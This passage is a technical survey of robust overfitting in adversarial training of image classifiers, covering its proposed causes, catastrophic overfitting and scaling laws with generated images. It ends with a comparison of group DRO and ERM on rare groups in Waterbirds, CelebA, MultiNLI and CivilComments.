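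*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) later measured robust overfitting in the 28-layer Wide ResNet, selecting the checkpoint by validation accuracy rather than test accuracy. The selected checkpoint came at epoch 86 of 400. Between that checkpoint and the last epoch, test accuracy fell from 55.2% to 46.2% under 40-step PGD and from 54.6% to 44.9% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also fell, by 2.2 points, unlike in the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues. In an 800-epoch run, the selected checkpoint came at epoch 88, and accuracy under attack was slightly lower than in the 400-epoch run, both at that checkpoint and at the last epoch.

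These figures are for training on the original 50,000 images alone. With 20 million generated images added, there was almost no decline. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) generates enough images that the training runs behind its scaling laws use each one only once. Such runs can show how robust error depends on model size and the amount of data, but not what happens when a large model trains repeatedly on a limited set.

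### Schedules, penalties and data augmentation

Because robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 began soon after a sudden drop in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, and the other three changed it linearly, along a cosine curve, or by raising and then lowering it. The error curves became smoother, but robust error still rose eventually, and no schedule produced a best checkpoint as good as the original schedule's. Moving the first drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%, compared with 46.7% for a drop at epoch 100. A slightly larger drop, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, lowered the best error to 46.0%, but the model still overfitted afterwards.

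They also tested four common remedies for ordinary overfitting on ResNet18:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the network's weights
- cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image
- mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels

The robust errors below were measured with the best setting tried for each remedy. The first row gives the error of the checkpoint chosen using validation images.

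| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |

The appendix gives a final error of 51.4% for the ℓ2 penalty, but the 8.8-point rise it lists from the best checkpoint is consistent with 55.2%.

Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on a similar schedule with none of these additions except a standard, weak ℓ2 penalty, had a final robust error of 55.1%. Relative to that figure, cutout and mixup removed most of the rise in robust error, although neither quite matched early stopping. Mixup also had a final clean error of 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for the checkpoint chosen by validation. When combined with early stopping, none of the four remedies lowered robust error by more than 0.4 points.

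Strong enough weight penalties removed the gap between robust training error and robust test error by making the network fit the training images poorly. Its test error was higher than with early stopping.

Of the additions Rice and colleagues tested, only the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues clearly improved on early stopping. With these images, the best robust error was 40.2%. However, test error still varied by almost 10 points between epochs after training error had levelled off, and the final average was 47.1%, so choosing a good checkpoint remained important.

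### Larger networks and double descent

Robust overfitting seems to conflict with double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, then rises, then falls again once the model is large enough. If longer training and a larger network both let a model fit its data more closely, one might expect both to reduce test error eventually.

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths and found that increasing width and training for longer have different effects. Final robust error followed a double descent curve as width increased, but at every width it was higher than the error of the best earlier checkpoint. With a width factor of 10, robust error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end of training. With a factor of 20, the largest that fitted on their hardware, it was 41.8% and 48.8%.

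Doubling the width lowered both errors, but the wider network at the end of training was still worse than the narrower one at its best checkpoint. The benefit of width agrees with Li and Li's experiments, but a larger network does not prevent the rise in error during training.

### Dependence on the radius

Robust overfitting is milder when the training attack is weaker. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust test accuracy declined more at the larger radii and much less at 2/255. Dong and colleagues had found no robust overfitting at small radii in a similar experiment. This fits with ordinary training, which corresponds to a radius of zero.

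The ℓ2 results of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and SVHN also suggest that robust overfitting increases with perturbation size. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates of an image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while the ℓ2 radius of 128/255 is only about 0.50. Robust error rose much less under the ℓ2 attack. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two attacks also differ in shape and the rises were nearly equal on CIFAR-100.

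The pattern changes beyond 8/255. Wei and colleagues report the following robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Training radius | Best | Last | Decline in points | Decline as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

Robust overfitting levels off above a radius of 8/255 when it is measured as the share of the best accuracy that is lost. The smaller declines at very large radii have been interpreted as weaker robust overfitting, but the best accuracy falls too, so the share lost hardly changes.

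### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps is slow, so some methods use a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Single-step training can fail in a different way, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under a PGD attack suddenly falls to almost zero.

A single large step finds a harmful perturbation only if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose the loss for some image rises until halfway to the edge of the allowed ball and then falls. A step that goes straight to the edge passes over the peak, so the network appears robust to the training attack. A PGD attack with smaller steps can stop near the peak and find the error.

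Rice and colleagues point out that catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, because the network fails on those too. Robust overfitting is a loss of test performance under the same attack used in training, and it cannot be detected from the training set.

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting can occur separately. With the recommended FGSM step size of 10/255, training on the 200-epoch schedule ended in catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A 50-epoch run with a learning rate that rose and then fell was in effect a form of early stopping. It avoided both problems and finished with a robust test error of 53.2%.

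More epochs also make catastrophic overfitting harder to prevent. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes a method with adjustable protection against it. Training for 52 epochs gave 47.8% robust accuracy, while training for 102 epochs required stronger protection and gave 47.2%.

### Learning curves and causes

A learning curve shows when robust test error starts to rise, by how much, and whether training error is still falling at that point. This distinguishes a growing generalisation gap from a failure to fit the training data. It does not identify the cause, because many things change together during training, including the learning rate, the size of the weights, and how closely the network fits difficult images.

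On CIFAR-10, the first drop in the learning rate appears to cause robust overfitting, but SVHN models overfitted before any drop. Rice and colleagues suggest that their starting rate of 0.01 was already low enough for overfitting to begin. A low rate may cause overfitting by letting the network fit individual images more closely, but the curve would look the same whether the underlying problem was the low rate or the closer fit.

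Several proposed explanations also predict this curve. Dong and colleagues attribute it to labels that train the network to be too confident on attacked images, and *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to low-quality training examples. Wei and colleagues argue that the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Testing one explanation against the others requires changing the suspected cause while keeping the network, the attack and the training schedule the same.

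## Experiments on the causes of robust overfitting and on the effect of more data

To find the cause of robust overfitting, researchers have changed the labels, the training images, the perturbations and the weights. Most trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack and 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues. In this setup, robust test accuracy under PGD peaks at about 52% soon after the learning rate first drops at epoch 100, and falls to about 44% by the end of training. Many different changes reduce this decline, so the success of a remedy is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

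### Random labels and softened labels

Dong and colleagues first tested whether a network can memorise attacked images. They gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can fit them only by memorising. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, but plain adversarial training did not converge. With the true labels, both methods fitted the training set almost perfectly.

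Both methods used the same network, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. The clean loss in TRADES dominates early training, and the network memorises the clean images before the attacked ones. Plain adversarial training has no such first stage, and its gradients are less stable. For two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂, Dong and colleagues prove that

change in the attacked gradient ≤ change in the clean gradient + 2εK

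where K measures how quickly the clean gradient changes with the input. The term 2εK remains even when θ₁ and θ₂ are almost identical, like the jumps in the stability bounds described earlier. When they started with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the attacked loss, plain adversarial training memorised the random labels too.

This shows that networks can memorise attacked images, but not that memorisation causes robust overfitting on true labels. Dong and colleagues attribute that overfitting to one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. Suppose an attack makes a cat look somewhat like a dog, so that a probability of 0.6 for "cat" would be reasonable. With a one-hot label, predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1. If the label were 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the loss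 would be lowest at 0.6. On this account, the network can become certain about such an image only by memorising it.

They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting is absent at small radii, where the one-hot label suits the attacked image better. Second, the hard images are largely the same for different networks. When they ranked the training images by loss under attack for two independently trained networks, the rank correlation was 0.85, which means that more than 90% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image, although a hard image can still have the right label.

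Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises the squared distance between this average and the prediction on the attacked image. They compared it with label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability to the other classes, and with co-teaching, in which two networks filter out examples with suspect labels for each other. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent.

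| Method | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 52.6 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Label smoothing | 53.7 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Co-teaching | 51.3 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.8 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 |

Label smoothing left more than half of the decline under PGD, so softening every label by the same amount is not enough to prevent it. Temporal ensembling softens each label differently and nearly removed the decline. But it also discourages sudden changes in the predictions for easy images, so its success does not prove that hard images with unsuitable labels are the cause. Co-teaching is more direct evidence for this cause because it leaves the remaining labels one-hot.

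### Removing hard or easy images

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* also links robust overfitting to hard images. It measures an image's learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly. Removing about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, starting with the least stable, eliminated robust overfitting in plain adversarial training. TRADES required removing about 50%. Removing the same number at random did not eliminate the overfitting.

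Up to 40% of the training set could be removed in this way before the best accuracy under AutoAttack fell by one percentage point. The least stable images often looked ambiguous and did not always fit their labels, which agrees with the explanation of Dong and colleagues. However, ordinary training on the less stable half of CIFAR-10 led to higher clean accuracy than training on the more stable half. The less stable images therefore contain useful information about the classes, even if adversarial training makes poor use of it.

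Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed images with low loss under attack, but remained strong when they removed those with high loss. They traced the effect mainly to images whose loss became low only after the learning rate had dropped, and suggested that the attack had become too weak for the network to learn anything useful about them.

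The two studies may be describing some of the same images. An image that the network misclassifies for 100 epochs and then memorises has low stability but also a low loss by the end. Removing the high-loss images at epoch 100 should still have removed many of these images, and a difference in timing may explain why it did not help. Yu and colleagues removed the high-loss images only after 100 epochs of training on them, but excluded low-loss images from the start. *Data Quality Matters* trained each network from scratch on the reduced set. It also ranked images by their record over several complete training runs, which should be more reliable than the loss at one point in training.

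Since removing images shrinks the training set, Yu and colleagues also tried raising the loss of any image whose loss was below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the correct class. One version multiplies the loss by whatever factor brings it up to 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.15 has ten times its usual influence on the weights. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 56.9% at both the best and the final checkpoint. Under AutoAttack, the decline between the two checkpoints nearly disappeared, but the network was much less robust, with accuracies of 28.1% and 26.9% compared with 48.0% and 42.1% for plain adversarial training.

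The result is also hard to interpret as evidence about the cause. Multiplying the loss makes the network train harder on easy images, while an earlier method by Zhang and co-authors reduced their influence. *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by partly the same team, points out that both approaches reduce robust overfitting.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the images from the effect of their perturbations. They compared three training runs that were identical up to epoch 100. After that, one continued unchanged, one dropped every image with a loss below 1.5, and one kept those images but stopped perturbing them. Dropping the images greatly reduced robust overfitting, but removing only their perturbations did not, so they concluded that the cause lies in the original images.

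The experiment shows that robust overfitting can occur without perturbations on the easy images. It does not rule out a role for perturbations in general, because the hard images were still perturbed. Leaving part of the training data unperturbed can also reduce robustness, so robustness in that run may have declined for a different reason than in the unchanged run.

### Training new networks on the attacked images

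An attack depends on the current network, so the perturbed images change during training even though the originals stay the same. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the perturbed images become harder to generalise from. Their induced-distribution experiment has four steps:

1. Run adversarial training and save the network at regular checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, use the saved network to attack all the training and test images, and store the results.
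3. Train a new network from scratch on the stored training images, with ordinary training and no further attack.
4. Measure the new network's error on the stored test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.9% at checkpoint 120, about when robust overfitting began. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both the error and the robust overfitting began to rise earlier in training. On MNIST, robust overfitting did not occur and the error stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao also varied the strength of the ℓ2 penalty on the weights. A stronger penalty reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new network's error, while a weaker one increased both.

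The new networks start from random weights, so details the old network memorised can reach them only through the perturbed images. Tian and Mao prove a generalisation bound that worsens as the attack scatters nearby inputs more widely. In their measurements, perturbations became smaller but more varied in direction later in training.

These results are correlations. Irregular perturbations might cause robust overfitting, or an overfitted network might produce irregular perturbations. The perturbations might also reveal the labels. The attack uses the correct label of every image, including the test images, so a consistent pattern of perturbations could help a new network recognise the class. The early error of 3.6% is no higher than the roughly 4% that Tian and Mao quote for ordinary training on clean images. Some of the later rise in error might therefore come from the loss of a helpful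 pattern rather than from harder images.

### Features that several classes share

In Wei and colleagues' account, the network stops using features that classes share, such as wheels. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a bird or a frog, but they also make "truck" more likely. Early in training, using them lowers the loss overall. Once the loss is low, much of it comes from the probability still on "truck", all of which a one-hot label penalises. The network can then lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

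To measure this, they break each class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They average these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. They then add up the positive similarities to score how much the classes share features. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum score is 90.

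The score was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. The average similarity between two classes therefore fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. The network at epoch 10 had a higher score than the final network but a lower robust accuracy (36.9% compared with 42.5%), so the score alone does not determine robustness.

The score also fell less at larger radii, from 18.9 to 8.7 at 12/255 and from 17.5 to 8.4 at 16/255, because the network had learned fewer shared features in the first place. When training used labels softened by a teacher network, the best and final scores were similar and robust overfitting was milder.

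Wei and colleagues support the account with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Where a feature is present, its value is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and where it is absent, its value is zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to the shared ones. Its training loss, apart from a ridge penalty, is the attacked score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. For two independent normal values, the average of the smaller one is μ − σ/√π, so the expected loss works out as

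−w₁(μ − 2ε) − w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Training drops the shared features once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, but keeps the classes' own features until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = σ = 1, the first threshold is about 0.22. At ε = 0.3, training therefore sets w₂ to zero, and a given wrong class beats the correct one under attack with probability 34%. Setting w₂ equal to w₁ would lower this to 29%, because the errors in two features partly cancel.

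The model shows why minimising a robust loss can discard features that would reduce robust error. But its loss is an average over the whole distribution, so the model has no gap between training and test data. It therefore describes a conflict between loss and error, as in the earlier logistic example with two coordinates, rather than overfitting to a sample. The network experiments concern overfitting, but they show only that the score and the accuracy changed together. In single-step training, the score also fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, so a low score may accompany any loss of robustness.

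### Flat minima and perturbed weights

Another possible explanation for robust overfitting is the shape of the loss around the trained weights. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. For example, two networks might both have a loss of 0.1, but changing a weight by v might raise the first network's loss to 0.1 + 2v² and the second's to 0.1 + 50v². At v = 0.1, their losses are 0.12 and 0.60. A new sample of data changes the loss surface slightly, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss may have a higher loss on test data.

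*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that the robust loss surface was flat before the best checkpoint and became sharper as the robust generalisation gap grew. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same pattern with measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can leave a network's predictions unchanged, so the same network could count as both flat and sharp under a measure that depends on the scale of the weights.

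Adversarial weight perturbation applies a second attack, to the network itself:

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w + v; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

In each layer, the length of the change v is at most a fraction γ of the length of the layer's weights, typically 0.5% or 1%. In each training step, the method attacks the images, moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, and calculates the gradient there. It then applies the update to the original weights. This adds about 8% to the training time.

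The method raised final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.4% to 54.7% under PGD, and on CIFAR-100 from 20.8% to 30.3%. It also raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4%, which early stopping alone cannot do. Under AutoAttack, the best accuracy of a 34-layer Wide ResNet rose from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES.

Flatness alone does not make a network robust. Among the methods compared in the paper, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest test accuracy, because the network had only about 60% robust accuracy on the training set. Weight perturbation produced a flatter surface at γ = 2% than at smaller values of γ, but both training and test accuracy fell.

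The paper also gives a theoretical argument, based on a bound for networks with random noise in their weights. In practice, however, random noise had almost no effect on test accuracy up to γ = 0.3, and above 0.6 it made the network hard to train. Only the worst-case perturbation improved robustness, so the bound explains at most part of the improvement.

Dong and colleagues tested flatness more severely by including networks trained on random labels, whose robust generalisation gap is very large. Three other measures of complexity, two based on the size of the weights and one on the curvature of the loss around the inputs, were sometimes lower for these networks than for networks trained on true labels. Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was more reliable, which supports its use as an indicator of the gap, whether or not it causes the gap.

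### Compatible explanations and decisive experiments

The explanations based on labels, shared features and flatness are compatible. Late in training, one-hot labels push the network towards certainty on attacked images, which it may reach by dropping shared features and moving into a sharp minimum. Softened labels counteract all three changes. Wei and colleagues found that softened labels preserve shared features, and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) found that another label-softening method produces a flatter loss surface.

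Weight perturbation also limits the model's certainty. Yu and colleagues (2022) tried a version that perturbs the weights only to raise the loss of low-loss images, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, with this version, the average probability of the correct class on the training data was only about 0.4 at epoch 200. Adding temporal ensembling did not improve robust accuracy further. This would be expected if both methods interrupt the same process, but one method may have left little for the other to improve.

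The main disagreement is over which images cause robust overfitting. One could settle it by copying a network at epoch 100 and training each copy differently from there. One copy would have softened labels only for images with low learning stability, another only for images with low current loss, and a third for an equal number of random images. Every copy would keep all its images and attacks. If softening the labels of unstable images stopped the overfitting but softening those of low-loss images did not, the explanation of Dong and colleagues would gain strong support. The opposite result would favour that of Yu and colleagues.

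One could test the role of shared features directly by keeping the labels one-hot and adding a penalty that prevents the similarity score from falling. To test the role of flatness, one could compare networks with the same robust training accuracy but different sharpness.

The role of the perturbations is harder to isolate. Using an earlier network to generate the attacks late in training would keep the perturbations regular, but it would also make them weaker against the current network. Robust accuracy might then fall just because the attacks are weaker.

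### Generated images and scaling laws

More data gives the network less opportunity to memorise individual images, whichever explanation is right. Earlier sections described the gains from unlabelled photographs and the near disappearance of robust overfitting with 20 million generated images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured the effect of more data more systematically by training Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images.

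The images came from generators of different quality. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The values ranged from 35.5 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the test loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. Poorer images increase B and E, so a larger number of them cannot fully make up for their quality.

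Image quality also affects how best to divide extra compute between network size and data set size. With the worst generator, the best use of ten times the compute is a network about 5.4 times as large and a data set about 1.9 times as large. With one of the best generators, the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7. Since these runs do not repeat images, the remaining gap between training and test performance comes largely from differences between generated and real images.

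The fitted laws showed that earlier record-setting models were too large for their training sets. With the same amount of compute, a 79-million-parameter network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the 267-million-parameter network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. The AutoAttack accuracy was a record in 2024, though later models may have surpassed it. The network trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones, so each of the 50,000 real images appeared more than a thousand times. Another network trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%. So most of the accuracy does not depend on repeated training on the real images, though the generators had learned from real images.

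The laws predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Matching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The best network took more than 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates the fitted curve by a factor of up to a billion. Two versions of the formula gave values of 0.48 and 0.52 for the irreducible loss E. The existence of a plateau is therefore more credible than its exact height. A new architecture or training method could also follow a different curve.

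### Attacked images that mislead people

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image shows. To check, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. They could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest of the 727 no longer showed any clear object.

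If people classified the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. These images therefore account for some of its 2,629 mistakes, but people could still recognise the other 1,902 images it got wrong.

The figure for people is uncertain because the study had only three participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than human vision, so the study does not measure how people would perform against an attack designed for them. The agreement between 90.5% and the predicted plateau could also be partly coincidence.

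The finding still matters for training, because adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the allowed ball, and at 8/255 this is not always true. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. For such images, a one-hot label is wrong, as Dong and colleagues suspected. Adding more images with the same radius and labelling rule would not solve this problem.

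### Training-data scale without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests used random changes, geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacks did not use the models' gradients or limit the size of the changes, so the results cannot be compared directly with accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

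They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Across the models, the average success rate in per cent followed

attack success = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. Ten times as much data goes with a reduction of about 3 percentage points, and a model ten times as large goes with a reduction of about 13. Models with more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), so the formula misstates the effect of data to the extent that it includes the effect of size.

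The type of data and training also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained without labels on carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The largest SigLIP models, trained on image–text pairs, came close but used about 155 times as many images. Because the models differ in several ways, these comparisons do not isolate the benefit of careful selection.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with geometric masks over half of the images. The networks generalised to masks with new structures but not to masks with new colours. As with target risk in DRO, training against one set of changes did not guarantee robustness to others.

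They cite work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust. In that work, extra computing helped attackers more than defenders at a fixed model size, although the balance shifted towards defenders as models grew. These comparisons measure robustness at different sizes and computing budgets, not the robust generalisation gap. Measuring that gap would require running the same attack on the prompts used in adversarial training and on new prompts from the same distribution, then comparing the success rates.

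## DRO compared with ERM on rare groups and natural distribution shifts

DRO is also meant to lower target risk when a population changes for reasons other than an attack. Researchers have tested this by scoring models on the rarest groups in a data set, and by training them on data from one place or year and testing them on data from another.

### Group DRO on three data sets

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared group DRO with ERM on data in which an irrelevant attribute usually accompanies a particular label. Each combination of attribute and label forms a group, and the usual association fails in the rare groups.

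- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.
- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The smallest of its four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The smallest of its six groups, sentences that follow despite a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

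They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentences. Their group DRO algorithm gives every group a share q_g and alternates two updates:

1. Multiply q_g by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the shares to sum to 1.
2. Take a gradient step in which the share of an example's group multiplies its loss.

Suppose two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, one update changes the shares to 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the second group would have a share of 0.88. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

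The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Data set | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
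| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard training, ERM and DRO both classified at least 99% of every training group correctly, so DRO had almost no training error left to reduce. On CelebA, the models generalised poorly to the worst group, where accuracy fell from about 100% on training images to 41% on test images.

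Sagawa and colleagues describe DRO and ERM as performing similarly under standard training, but DRO scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds. Their reported standard errors there are below 2 points, so the choice of test images does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the theorem showing that reweighted training converges to ERM applies in the limit of very long training.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. A network trained with it cannot fit every image, and the objective determines which errors remain. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would lower average training accuracy by only 1.2 points but reduce worst-group accuracy to zero, so group DRO penalises these errors more heavily than ERM does. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for DRO. The penalty also kept the generalisation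 gap small, so most of DRO's advantage remained on the test set.

Strong regularisation lowered ERM's accuracy on the rare image groups, so comparing both methods at that setting exaggerates the benefit of DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

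### Correcting for group size

Even a regularised network generalises less well from a small group. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy under DRO was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss and minimise

max over groups g of { training loss of g + C/√n_g }

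where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, in which the gap shrinks like 1/√n. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The smallest group must then reach a training loss 0.23 lower before DRO treats the two as equal.

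This correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it added only 1.1 points. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the correction was too strong and the large groups did worse. The correction would have no effect in ERM because the added terms amount to a constant.

### Group balancing

Sampling every group equally often is a simpler way to protect a rare group. In the same experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, fairly close to DRO, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM.

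In theory, ERM with fixed group weights can always match DRO when the loss is convex in the parameters, but finding the right weights requires solving the DRO problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 on both. DRO chooses the third because its worst-group loss is lowest. For any weights that sum to 1, the third model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one of the others has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted ERM never chooses the third.

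Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested balancing more thoroughly. They added a fourth data set, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. Reweighting means sampling each group or class equally often, while subsampling means discarding examples until every group or class is as small as the smallest. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

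| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
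| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

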